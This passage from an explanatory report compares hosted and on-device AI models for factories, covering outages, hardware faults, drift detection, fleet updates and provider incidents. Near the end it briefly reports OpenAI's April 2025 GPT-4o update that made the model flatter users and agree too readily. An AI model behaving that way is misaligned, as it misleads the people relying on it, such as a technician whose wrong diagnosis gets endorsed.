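4. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent had stopped responding. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) specifies that these were the servers in North America.

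The fault behind Microsoft's Outlook outage spread worldwide because a mechanism that should have contained it also failed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Repairs were slow because engineers had to restart each server, patch it and restart it again. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that Microsoft's tests had missed the defect partly because they used weaker machines with fewer processor cores. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* that companies running their own Exchange email servers were unaffected.

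### Effects on AI services and factories

The two Azure OpenAI incidents directly affected hosted models. Requests failed intermittently or took longer, so a plant might have received some answers on time, some late and some not at all. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic reported errors in the connectors that let their models read Microsoft mail and calendars. An assistant can therefore fail because it can't reach its data, even if the model is running.

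Smaller incidents are much more common. Outage Roundup (2026) counted 388 incidents at Anthropic, 337 at OpenAI and 31 at Azure over 12 months, including minor ones. Companies differ in what they publish and what they offer, so these counts can't be compared directly as measures of reliability. IncidentHub (2026) warns against using such counts to rank providers.

None of these accounts names a factory that stopped because a hosted AI model was unavailable. The electric vehicle maker Workhorse postponed a results call in November, but that is not a production stoppage. Companies have little reason to publicise such failures, however, and few plants seem to let a remote model control a line, so the outage record can't settle the argument between Brown and Volkswagen.

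TMJ4 News' *Network outage halts production, impacting workers at Foxconn’s Mount Pleasant campus* (2026) reports that production at the large Wisconsin factory stopped early on a Friday in May 2026 and had not resumed several days later, according to employees. Foxconn described a technical problem with its IT systems. Some workers suspected a cyberattack, which the company had not confirmed. A local model that needed the same network would not have helped.

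A hotel pool in Germany provides a case of physical harm, although no AI was involved. On 13 November a faulty dosing system put too much chlorine into the water and injured 15 guests, four of whom went to hospital. Fakti.bg's *15 visitors injured after Microsoft outage at amusement park in Germany* reports that the automatic safety system emailed a warning that never reached the staff. The operator blamed the Microsoft outage, according to EconoTimes' *German Hotel Operator Says Chlorine Alert Failed Amid Microsoft Outage; 15 Hurt* (2026). A siren beside the pool would not have depended on email. The dosing fault caused the leak and the outage removed a warning, so *Microsoft’s Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned* (Wilkins, 2026) goes too far in treating the injuries as a direct result of the outage.

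### How local devices fail

A cheap computer's processor slows down in a hot cabinet to avoid damage, which is called thermal throttling. Renney and colleagues cite earlier tests in which throttling was one of the main limits on a language model running continuously, but their own runs were too short to show it.

Even modest throttling can cause serious delays on a busy device. Suppose DINOSaur receives ten evenly spaced pictures a second and takes 92 milliseconds to process each one. If the processor slows by 20 per cent, each picture takes 115 milliseconds, so the device finishes only 8.7 a second. After one minute, 78 pictures are waiting, and the newest will wait about nine seconds.

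Memory cards wear out because each storage cell survives a limited number of writes. Suppose a 32 GB card can withstand 3,000 complete rewrites, or 96,000 GB in total. A device that saves ten 200-kilobyte pictures a second writes about 173 GB a day and would reach that limit in 18 months. If it saved only 1 GB a day, wear would not matter. A sudden power cut can also interrupt a write and leave the device unable to restart. Engineers can reduce both risks by keeping the operating system on storage that the device doesn't write to.

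Memory errors are harder to notice. An accidental change to one bit in memory can change a stored weight. In the earlier 8-bit example, a change in the most significant bit would turn a weight of 0.30 into about −0.70, and the model would use the wrong value until the device reloaded it. Servers commonly have memory that corrects single-bit errors, but many cheap boards don't. Software can check the loaded weights against a stored checksum (a short number computed from the file) and reload them if they don't match.

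Repair is often the slowest part of recovering from a device failure. Someone has to notice that the device has stopped, find a replacement and install the right AI model on it. With memory in short supply in 2026, a plant without spares could wait weeks for a new board.

### Shared and separate failures

A hosted model needs both the network and the provider to be working. If each is available 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently:

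0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998, or 99.8 per cent

The plant loses about 17.5 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If all its sites depend on the same network and provider, they lose those hours at the same time. A single 22-hour outage would exceed the allowance for the whole year.

For local hardware, assume a fleet of 200 devices with a mean time between failures of 50,000 hours each, or about 5.7 years:

200 × 8,760 ÷ 50,000 = about 35 failures a year

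The 50,000-hour figure is only an assumption, and a plant should use its own repair records once it has them. The table compares total losses in station-hours, where one station-hour is one station stopped for one hour.

| Arrangement for 200 stations | Station-hours lost per year | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | about 3,500 | All stations stop together |
| Local devices, replaced within 24 hours | about 840 | One station stops at a time |
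| Local devices, replaced after two weeks | about 11,800 | One or two stations are out at any moment |

Local devices lose less time overall than the hosted model if the plant replaces failed ones within about 100 hours. If replacement takes longer, the hosted model loses less time, although a plant may still prefer losing one station for two weeks to losing all 200 for a day.

The plant can keep spare boards to replace those that fail separately, but spare boards cannot restore a data centre. If a new board takes four weeks to arrive, the plant can expect about 2.7 failures in that time, and six spares would be enough in 98 per cent of such periods. Six 8 GB Raspberry Pis cost $1,050 at 2026 prices.

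A backup helps only if the fault that disables the main system doesn't disable the backup too. Two internet connections that are each available 99.9 per cent of the time would both be down for only about half a minute a year if they failed independently. If a tenth of all failures hit both, perhaps because the cables run through the same trench, both would be down for almost an hour a year. Cloud providers face the same problem. Azure divides some regions into availability zones, groups of data centres that are supposed to fail separately, yet the cooling faults in West US 2 affected all three zones. Uptime Institute notes that the multi-region outages of 2025 probably caused downtime even for customers who had planned to switch regions.

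Local devices can fail together too if they share a power supply, a network switch or a faulty update. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how a router problem at one US Federal Aviation Administration site led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. A summer heatwave could also disable many devices in the same week, and the figure of 35 separate failures does not account for this.

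A plant may need only local storage for data that can wait. Jason Pennington of the instrument maker Endress+Hauser says in *Making Cloud-Based Maintenance & EAM More Resilient* (Labs, 2026) that local systems can process critical data immediately and synchronise it once the connection returns. He acknowledges this costs more than relying on the cloud alone.

### Local models that need a cloud login

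A local model gains little if it has to contact a cloud service before it can run, as some software does to check its licence or fetch a temporary login token. Suppose each local device is available 99.95 per cent of the time, as it would be with repairs within 24 hours, but every answer also requires the network and a login service, each available 99.9 per cent of the time. Total availability then falls to 99.75 per cent, which means about 22 hours of downtime a year. That is worse than the fully hosted model, and the plant also has 200 devices to maintain.

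On 3 February 2026, Azure customers in two US regions had trouble obtaining login tokens for about six hours because automatic retries had overloaded the service that issues them. According to Microsoft, an earlier stage of the incident disrupted some operations on servers managed through Azure Arc, which companies use to manage machines outside Microsoft's cloud, including ones on their own premises.

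The number of devices an outage stops depends heavily on how long their tokens or licences last. If they last one hour, an outage can stop all 200 devices within an hour. If they last 30 days and the devices renew on different dates, a 22-hour outage would stop about six. Renewing a week before expiry would keep all 200 running.

Devices should also keep a working copy of their settings. During the 30 September outage, some gateways that connect companies' own sites to Azure couldn't fetch their configuration and lost the connection. According to Microsoft, after about 30 minutes of failed attempts they loaded the last good configuration from local storage and reconnected. Engineers can test whether a plant device works offline by disconnecting it from the internet, restarting it and leaving it running for longer than its token or licence lasts.

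## Differences between devices and drift after installation

A device can answer on time but give worse answers than the ones engineers approved. This commonly happens because the device prepares its data differently from the computer used for testing, or because conditions in the plant change until the data no longer resemble the training examples. Engineers call the loss of accuracy from changing conditions drift.

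### From the lens to the model

Several pieces of hardware and software, working in sequence, produce the grid of numbers that an inspection model receives. Any of them can change the numbers without triggering an error message.

| Step | Purpose | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Lens and sensor | Turn light into electrical readings | Slightly poor focus blurs a hairline crack |
| Image processing | Corrects colours and reduces noise | Noise reduction smooths away a faint scratch |
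| File compression | Makes the picture smaller to store or send | Compression removes fine texture |
| Resizing | Fits the picture to the model's input | A different method makes thin lines jagged |
| Number format | Puts brightness and colour in the form the model expects | The software swaps red and blue |
| Chip library | Runs the model's calculations on the processor | A faulty routine returns wrong results |

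Mistakes in the number format are particularly hard to notice. Cameras usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Some models are trained on values rescaled to between −1 and 1, and others on values between 0 and 1. If the software gives 0-to-1 values to a model trained on −1 to 1, black becomes 0, which was mid-grey in the training data. The picture is effectively washed out, but the model still gets many answers right.

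### One model on five phones

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, measured how much such differences matter on phones. They mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room and used each one to photograph the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. They then ran all the photos through the same small image classifier, MobileNetV2.

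Accuracy was similar for all five phones, at 59 to 64 per cent. But for 14 to 17 per cent of the pictures, the model was right about at least one phone's photo and wrong about another's. Cidon and colleagues call this share instability:

instability = pictures with at least one right and one wrong answer ÷ all pictures

Pictures that the model gets wrong on every phone do not count as unstable.

Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because it measures how many errors are made, not which parts are misjudged. If two stations inspect the same 1,000 parts and each misjudges 30, both are 97 per cent accurate. Instability is zero if they misjudge the same 30 parts, but 6 per cent if they misjudge 30 each with no overlap, because whether those 60 parts pass then depends on which station inspects them.

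Every unstable picture involves at least one error, so instability can't exceed the sum of the devices' error rates. The phones were wrong about 40 per cent of the time, so a lot of disagreement was possible. Two inspection stations that are each right 99.5 per cent of the time can disagree on at most 1 per cent of parts. The figure of 14 to 17 per cent therefore can't be used to predict instability in a good inspection model. It also depends on the number of devices, since adding a phone can increase the number of unstable pictures but never reduce it.

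Cidon and colleagues then looked for the causes by varying one step at a time.

| What they varied | Instability |
|---|---|
| Quality setting of JPEG files | 7.6% |
| File format | 9.66% |
| Image-processing software | 14.11% |
| Phone processor and operating system | 0.64% |

Accuracy changed by only half a percentage point across the three JPEG settings. The image-processing figure is less direct than the others because phones' own processing isn't fully accessible, so Cidon and colleagues used two photo-editing programs as stand-ins. For the last test, they gave five phones identical image files, and the small difference in results came from how two of the phones decoded JPEGs. With lossless PNG files, all five phones gave the same results. They did not test differences between lenses or in lighting.

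Most unstable photos had low confidence scores, like the borderline cases whose results change after compression. Some had high confidence on one phone and low confidence on another, so a plant that rechecks only low-confidence results would miss some unstable photos.

Cidon and colleagues report that retraining a model to handle differences between devices cut instability by 75 per cent. Their method pairs each training photo with a second phone's photo of the same object and penalises the model for representing the two differently. The 75 per cent figure seems to compare instability of about 15 per cent in the original test, on five phones, with 3.91 per cent in a later test on two. Ordinary retraining gave 7.22 per cent in the later test, so the special method cut instability by about 46 per cent compared with ordinary retraining.

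A plant that buys a new type of camera may need only a few extra pictures for this. Instability was 4.22 per cent with ten photos of each type of object from the second phone. Randomly distorting the colours, contrast and compression of the existing photos, instead of adding new ones, gave 4.52 per cent at best.

### Faults in preparation and conversion

In *ML-EXRAY*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) studied mistakes developers make when moving a model to a device. Their tool records the data at each stage on the device, runs the same data through a correct version on a workstation, and compares the two. The fault is in how the picture was prepared if the two already differ when it enters the model, or in a later layer's calculations if they first differ there.

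They introduced one preparation fault at a time into several image classifiers on phones. Every model kept running, but accuracy fell.

| Fault | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1–3% |
| Red and blue swapped | 7–19% |
| Wrong brightness scale | up to 20% |
| Picture rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

The effect depends on the task. For models that find objects in pictures, swapped colours or the wrong scale reduced performance by at most 4 per cent, and the resizing method made little difference. A fixed camera above a conveyor is also less likely than a phone to be rotated, except perhaps after a repair.

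Converting a model to run on a phone lowered accuracy by another 1 to 2 per cent, even without quantization. Quantization exposed worse faults. One 8-bit version of MobileNetV2 had an accuracy of zero because the fast routine for one type of layer was faulty. A reference routine gave correct results but took about 22 seconds per picture, compared with a tenth of a second with the fast one. A newer model, MobileNetV3, failed even with the reference routine, and Qiu and colleagues traced that fault to a different type of layer.

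The researchers reported both faults to the developers, who have since had five years to improve the software. Total failures are easy to find, since some of these models gave the same answer to every picture. Plant staff are more likely to overlook the 1 to 3 per cent lost to a different resizing method. Engineers can check for it by running the same saved pictures on the test computer and on the installed device. This won't detect differences in the lens, the sensor or the lighting, so they also need to photograph the same physical parts at each station.

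### Board software and ageing fleets

*Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (Muthu, 2026) extends this work to industrial computers. The paper reviews vendors' documents and earlier research but doesn't report a new field trial. Muthu is a software team lead at Advantech, which sells industrial computers.

His main addition is the board support package, the low-level software that starts a particular board and connects its hardware to the operating system. It includes the drivers, which control parts such as the camera and the AI chip. A new driver might change the camera's exposure, drop some frames or resize the picture before the inspection program receives it, even though the program and the model file stay the same.

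Drivers can also affect speed. If the driver and the AI software don't match, the model may run on the main processor without any warning. The slowdown might not be noticeable in a short demonstration, but it would lengthen response times on a busy line. Muthu recommends checking that the model is running on the AI chip and treating any unreported switch to the main processor as a defect.

Vibration monitoring has similar problems. Suppose engineers trained a model on 10,000 readings a second, but the installed driver supplies 8,000. Software that assumes 10,000 will report a 120-hertz vibration as 150 hertz, and the model may not recognise it as a sign of a worn bearing. Muthu suggests feeding a known tone through the sensor circuit to find such errors before setting alarm thresholds.

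The longer devices stay in service, the harder it is to keep them alike. Muthu cites research finding that embedded devices can be more than five years old where reliability matters. By then, a plant may have several board revisions and driver versions under one product name, and the memory shortage of 2026 has made identical replacements harder to buy. Muthu advises plants to record the exact board revision and software version of every device. Otherwise, an engineer investigating false alarms at one station may not know how its device differs from the others.

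Muthu infers that the results from phones carry over to factory cameras. The kinds of fault are probably the same, but factory cameras may well vary less, because a plant can fix their exposure and often use uncompressed pictures, whereas phones can adjust their image processing to each scene.

### What drift does to an inspection model

Even a stable device can become less accurate when the plant around it changes. A new supplier's steel may be shinier, or a replacement lamp may be brighter. A worn cutting tool leaves different marks, and a pump may vibrate differently in summer. Some of these changes happen overnight and others take months.

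*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, distinguishes two kinds of change. If X is the input and Y is the correct answer:

- Data drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs. The new lamp makes every picture brighter, but a scratched part is still a scratched part.
- Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the correct answer for a given input. The plant decides to reject half-millimetre scratches that it used to accept, although the pictures look the same.

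The meaning of "concept drift" varies between sources. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models for microcontrollers, uses the term for any unexpected difference between the training data and the data a device receives in operation.

Data drift often causes false alarms, because an anomaly detector gives a high score to anything that differs from its training images. *NFAD* (2026) lists changes in light, background, viewpoint and camera set-up that can make defect-free parts look abnormal. The effect depends on the type of change and the model. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested two versions of one detector on MVTec AD 2, which shows the same products under several kinds of lighting. Underexposure made both versions worse, while overexposure made little difference.

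Under one lighting change, the first version lost 5.1 points of AUROC, which measures how well anomaly scores separate pictures of defective parts from pictures of sound ones. The second lost only 1.7 points, but it lost 9.3 on a measure of how well it located the defects, where the first lost 4.3. The second version would therefore suit a plant that only rejects parts, though the first might be better if the system also shows inspectors where to look. The comparison uses one training run of each version, so the differences may partly be chance.

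Some detectors are very sensitive to lighting. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that a detector called MSFlow scored 51.1 per cent lower at locating defects under mixed lighting on MVTec AD 2 than on the standard test. According to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), the image features PatchCore uses make it more robust to drift but worse at finding small defects. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) repeats a warning from RobustAD, an earlier benchmark, that robustness to simulated changes may not carry over to real ones.

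Detectors that do well in the laboratory can also perform poorly in production before any drift occurs. Baitieva and colleagues, who work at the car-parts maker Valeo and at Intel, note that some detectors score above 99.9 per cent on the original MVTec AD. On a set of real production images with more than 20 types of defect, PatchCore had the best AUROC, 88 per cent. But with the threshold set to miss only 2 per cent of the bad parts, it passed just 16.5 per cent of the good ones, so the plant would have to recheck the other 83.5 per cent.

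### Detecting drift without correct answers

The most direct way to find drift is to compare the model's answers with the correct ones, called labels. In a factory, labels arrive late or not at all, because nobody reinspects every part. A device can still monitor the model's inputs, outputs and confidence.

A simple way to check whether inputs have changed is to track their average brightness. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) describes a more general test, in which engineers train a second model to tell recent data from older data. If that model does better than guessing, the inputs have changed.

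For outputs, a plant can use a control chart, the method factories have long used to monitor their processes. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, apply this kind of statistics to models with limited computing power. Suppose an anomaly detector's scores normally average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05. For batches of 100 parts:

standard error of the average = 0.05 ÷ √100 = 0.005

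The device raises an alert when a batch average is more than three standard errors from normal, which means below 0.185 or above 0.215. If a new lamp raises the true average to 0.22, about 84 per cent of batches will trigger an alert.

To monitor the model's confidence, the device can count the cases that fall close to the decision threshold. A rise in this count suggests that more parts are hard for the model to classify. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) reports that this method gave far fewer false alarms than monitoring the inputs alone.

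All these checks produce some false alarms. In the control-chart example, about 0.27 per cent of normal batches would fall outside the limits by chance. A line that makes 100,000 parts (1,000 batches) a day would therefore get about three false alerts a day. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that a genuine shift may also be harmless. For example, brighter pictures don't necessarily cause errors.

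Rare faults are hard to detect from an average, and they may be the ones a plant most wants to find. Suppose 20 of the day's 100,000 parts have a new kind of crack that raises their scores by 0.3, still below the alarm threshold. The daily average rises by only 0.00006, less than half its standard error, so the chart won't show that the model is missing all 20.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) proves that a device can't detect concept drift without labels if the mix of inputs stays the same. The device can monitor only quantities that it calculates from the inputs, including the model's answers and confidence, so the mix of those quantities stays the same too. In the study's tests, such drift produced exactly zero change in every measure. The study was about risk decisions, but the proof also applies to a factory. When a plant tightens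 its standard for scratches, a person has to tell the model's developers or check a sample of parts.

### Adapting to drift on the device

A plant that finds drift usually retrains the model, then installs the new version across its fleet as a separate task. Raghuwanshi and colleagues favour federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and sends only the resulting parameters to a central computer, which combines them into one model and sends it back. They cover retraining in response to drift but not how to detect it, so the plant still needs a way to know when to retrain.

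Training needs far more memory than inference. Raghuwanshi and colleagues cite tests in which ordinary training of a small image model used 2,939 kilobytes, more than ten times the memory of a Raspberry Pi Pico. A method that updates only the most useful parameters and plans its calculations in advance used 141 kilobytes and reached the same accuracy. Training with low-precision numbers can also reduce accuracy. On a collection of car pictures, accuracy was 31.2 per cent at 8 bits, compared with 56.7 per cent at 32 bits. Rescaling the size of each update raised the 8-bit result to 55.2 per cent.

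Full retraining may be avoidable. *SPARC* (2026) corrects an installed anomaly detector using pictures from the incoming lot of parts. On two image collections with deliberate changes in conditions, it improved all seven detectors that used the corrected features directly to score images. On two collections without such changes, the effects were smaller and mixed. Any method that learns from new parts depends on those parts being sound. If every part in a lot has the same defect, the correction could make the defect look normal.

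### How much hosting would help

Most of these problems affect hosted models too. Their pictures come from the same lenses and lamps, and a new supplier's steel differs just as much from the steel in their training data. In the phone experiments by Cidon and colleagues, image processing and file compression caused far more disagreement than processors did. Moving the model to a data centre does not change the camera's own processing, and the plant may have to compress its pictures more heavily to upload them.

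Cloud hosting gives engineers more uniform hardware. They can use one version of the software to resize pictures and convert numbers for every site, and they avoid faults specific to a particular edge chip. Results can still vary slightly on a single server, as Blagojevich and Sunderland found with language models. None of these studies ran the same factory pictures on hosted and local hardware, so the size of hosting's advantage is unknown.

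A local fleet can get some of the benefit of central hosting by sending each station's average scores to one computer. If only one station's average changes, the most likely cause is its camera or lamp. If all the averages change in the same week, engineers should first check for a new supplier or a recent software update.

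## Updating models on many devices, and changes to hosted models

After engineers retrain a model to correct drift, they still have to get the new version to every place that uses it. A hosted model runs as one service, so its operator can change it for every plant at once. A fleet of 10,000 local devices needs 10,000 successful installations, and at any time some of those devices will be switched off, out of storage or offline. Updating local devices is slower, but it gives a plant more control over when its model changes.

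Control over a hosted model varies too. A company that trains its own inspection model and runs it on rented servers decides when to replace the model, while one that rents a language model from Anthropic or OpenAI leaves most of that decision to the provider.

### How a local update works

A careful update has eight steps:

1. Engineers build the new model for each type of hardware. A file made for a Jetson's graphics processor won't run on a bare Raspberry Pi, and an old driver may not support one of the new model's layers.
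2. They test each build on the hardware that will run it. Five board types with three driver versions each make 15 combinations, and a team that tests only the commonest ones will miss faults in the rest.
3. They put the model into one package with its alarm threshold and the software that prepares its data, then sign the package. If they send these parts separately, a device may combine a new model with an old threshold.
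4. Each device downloads the package. Offline sites miss it, and a weak connection may break off partway.
5. The device stores the new version beside the old one and checks that the file is complete. If the storage is full, the update stops here.
6. At a time the plant has agreed to, the device restarts with the new version. If it is in the middle of a job, it has to wait.
7. It then checks its own health. If the check is too simple, a faulty model will pass.
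8. The device makes the new version its default or returns to the old one, which engineers call rolling back. Rollback fails if the new version has changed saved data into a form that the old one can't read.

A power cut during an update could leave a device with no working model if the update overwrites the only copy. Two storage slots prevent this. The device writes the new version to the spare slot, checks it against a checksum, and only then changes a small record that names the slot to use at the next start. If the power fails before that change, the old version is still complete. The bootloader, the program that starts the device, can also count failed starts and return to the old slot after, say, three.

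Two slots take twice the space. An 8-billion-parameter language model at 4 bits occupies 4.5 GB, so two copies use 9 GB of a 32 GB card. A Raspberry Pi Pico has 2 MB of permanent storage, so it can't hold two copies of a 1.2 MB package. On larger devices, old logs and saved pictures are more likely to fill the storage, so engineers should reserve space for the second slot from the beginning.

Large models are also slow to send. Suppose a site has 200 devices that each download the 4.5 GB model over a shared connection of 100 megabits (0.1 gigabits) per second:

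200 × 4.5 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 0.1 gigabits per second = 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours

If a plant server downloads the file once and passes it on over the local network, the outside connection is busy for only six minutes. A 100-kilobyte vibration model would reach all 200 devices in under two seconds with or without the server.

Maintenance windows, the periods when a plant allows changes, often cause longer delays. Suppose a plant stops its lines once a month. If a company releases an update in three stages and each stage has to wait for the next stop, the last devices get it two to three months after it is ready. At an air-gapped site, somebody also has to carry the file in.

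The fleet runs a mix of versions during those months, so two stations may judge the same part differently. An engineer comparing their alarm rates could mistake the difference for drift. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering for Large Language Models*, list compatibility between versions among the main maintenance problems for language models. They recommend automated regression tests, which check that a new version still handles the cases the old one got right.

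A health check that only confirms the program is running would have passed Qiu and colleagues' zero-accuracy model. A better check runs saved pictures with known answers and measures the response time. The device can do this in a minute or two, before it handles any real parts.

Muthu wants engineers to prove before release that they can update a device, return it to the old version and recover it in the field. He lists a rollback test result among the documents a team should have before shipping. That seems sensible, because an untested rollback procedure may fail in an emergency.

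### Updates on devices without batteries

Some very small sensors have no battery. They collect energy from light, heat or radio waves, store it in a capacitor and may lose power many times a day. Losing power during an update can leave a mixture of old and new code that no longer runs.

In their June 2026 survey, Raghuwanshi and colleagues compare two ways of sending updates to such devices. The older method, FLoRa, collects the whole update in working memory before installing any of it. A power failure erases that memory, so the device has to collect everything again. A 2025 method by Wei and colleagues divides the update into small blocks and installs each one separately. When the voltage drops, the device saves the current block and its place in the process, then continues from there once power returns. It also saves energy by not restarting after each block.

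The tests used LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network. Resuming an interrupted update took about 67.5 millijoules with FLoRa and 2.5 millijoules with the newer method. A sensor that collects one milliwatt of power would need about 67.5 seconds to gather enough energy for FLoRa and 2.5 seconds for the newer method.

With a 10-millifarad capacitor, the newer method finished the update in about 1.35 seconds and FLoRa never finished. The energy in a capacitor is:

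energy = ½ × capacitance × voltage²

If the capacitor were charged to 3.3 volts, a common supply voltage for small chips, it would hold about 54 millijoules. FLoRa would then need more than a full charge just to resume after an interruption, so it could never make progress.

Retraining is the easiest kind of update for these devices because the new weights fit exactly where the old ones were. If new program code is longer than the code it replaces, the method stores the extra instructions elsewhere in memory and adds a jump to them and back.

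Most factory devices run on mains power and don't need to save energy this way. But the same approach helps a gateway with a poor radio link, because it can resume an interrupted download from the last complete block.

### Releasing an update in stages

Suppose an update makes 0.5 per cent of devices fail. On a fleet of 10,000, that means 50 repairs, perhaps at dozens of sites. A company can reduce the number by installing the update on a small group first and stopping if any device fails. If failures are independent, then:

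chance of at least one failure in the trial = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of devices that fail and n is the number in the trial. The last column below assumes that the company stops after the trial if it sees a failure, and otherwise updates everything.

| Devices in the trial | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failed devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | – | 50 |
| 100 | 39% | about 30 |
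| 500 | 92% | about 6 |
| 1,000 | 99% | about 5 |

Even if an update works on all 100 devices in a trial, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which would mean 300 failures across a fleet of 10,000. Increasing the trial from 500 to 1,000 devices gains very little here, because the larger trial itself causes about five failures.

The choice of devices for a trial can matter more than the number. Suppose all 50 failures would occur among 500 devices with an old board revision, so one in ten of those would fail. A trial on 30 of them would have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. A trial of any size at a new plant with none of the old boards would not reveal the problem.

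Ordinary breakdowns make it harder to tell whether an update caused a failure. At the 50,000 hours between failures assumed earlier, 500 devices would have one or two breakdowns in a week even without an update. Engineers therefore need to compare the trial group with similar devices that still run the old version.

A staged release is much better at catching crashes than lost accuracy, because a device that misses a few more cracks still appears to work normally. To catch lost accuracy, engineers can run the new model in shadow mode, where it checks the same parts as the old one but doesn't control anything. They then review the parts where the models' results differ before switching to the new model. The device needs enough memory and processing time for both models, which is a problem on the cheapest boards.

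The best-known example of a fast faulty release is CrowdStrike's security update of 19 July 2024. The faulty file contained detection settings, not an AI model. It made the company's program look for a 21st input value when there were only 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million computers. Many crashed again at every restart before they could download the correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand.

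CrowdStrike's customers could already delay new versions of the program, but settings files of this kind went to all of them at once. The company later began releasing those files in stages too. For a plant, the equivalent mistake would be to test each new model carefully but send a new alarm threshold to every station at once.

Updating cautiously also delays better models. Bensalem, Gentzen and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off for mobile phone networks in *Efficient Self-Learning and Model Versioning for AI-native O-RAN Edge*. Network operators expect to run hundreds of small applications with their own models, which the researchers argue is too many to update manually. Their software determines whether to replace a running model by comparing the expected gain in accuracy with the delay and disruption of starting a new copy.

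In simulations, the software tended not to update models in the fastest control loops, which react in under 10 milliseconds. It updated models more readily in slower loops, where a replacement barely affected response times. A plant could follow a similar rule by updating its maintenance-forecasting model often and its reject-gate model only at planned stops. However, Bensalem and colleagues assume that every new version is more accurate than the last, which a plant can't take for granted.

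### When a hosted update goes wrong

Hosted models fail after updates too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that worsened Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The faults were in the software that directed requests to servers and chose each token, not in the models, which Anthropic had not changed.

The longest fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers intended for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers.

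The problem affected users unevenly, because a user whose first request reached the wrong server usually got the same server again. About 30 per cent of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A plant might have had no noticeable problems for weeks, or poor answers for a whole afternoon.

The other two faults began with updates in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other could make the software discard the most probable next token. Engineers had removed a workaround from December 2024 because they believed they had fixed the problem it addressed, but it had also been hiding a separate fault in the compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip.

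Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety tests and tried changes on small groups first, but none of these caught the faults. This was partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its test scores hardly changed. Privacy controls also slowed the investigation by limiting which conversations engineers could read. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and planned continuous quality checks on the live service.

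Even a central correction took two weeks to deploy. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes a status notice that dates the end of the routing fault to 4 September. According to the later account, Anthropic only began deploying the correction that day. It finished on its own platform on 16 September and on Amazon's Bedrock service on 18 September, more than six weeks after the fault first appeared.

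Customers' experience of the same model also varied between cloud companies. The share of requests that were misdirected peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's service. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, so the hardware behind a hosted model is less uniform than it appears to customers.

OpenAI had a different kind of failure when an update to its GPT-4o model, released on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Results from its standard tests and small user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. A maintenance assistant with this fault might agree with a technician's wrong diagnosis.

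There are few similar public accounts for industrial edge models, but their vendors also have fewer users to complain in public, so the small number of reports is only weak evidence that local updates go wrong less often.

### Retired and suspended models

Providers also withdraw models that still work. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that developers would lose access to GPT-4.5 Preview three months later. Anthropic's policy that year was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Sixty days may be enough for a chat assistant, but a plant that tests every change and installs it during a monthly shutdown would have little time to spare.

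In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to a model without notice. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June. The order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

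The government lifted the controls 18 days later (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and access returned on 1 July. A few government-approved organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before. Customers who rented Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer than Anthropic's direct customers.

The service also behaved differently when it returned. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Anthropic added a classifier, a separate model that checks requests, to block more cybersecurity tasks. Blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and users received a notice. Anthropic warned that the classifier might also block some legitimate coding and debugging requests. Requests about controller programs or network faults might trigger it, though nobody seems to have published a test on industrial requests.

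The testing group BridgeMind claimed that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and blamed the new safeguards. IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid* reported that nobody had independently verified the results. If most blocked requests really went to Opus 4.8, the score would reflect a mix of two models.

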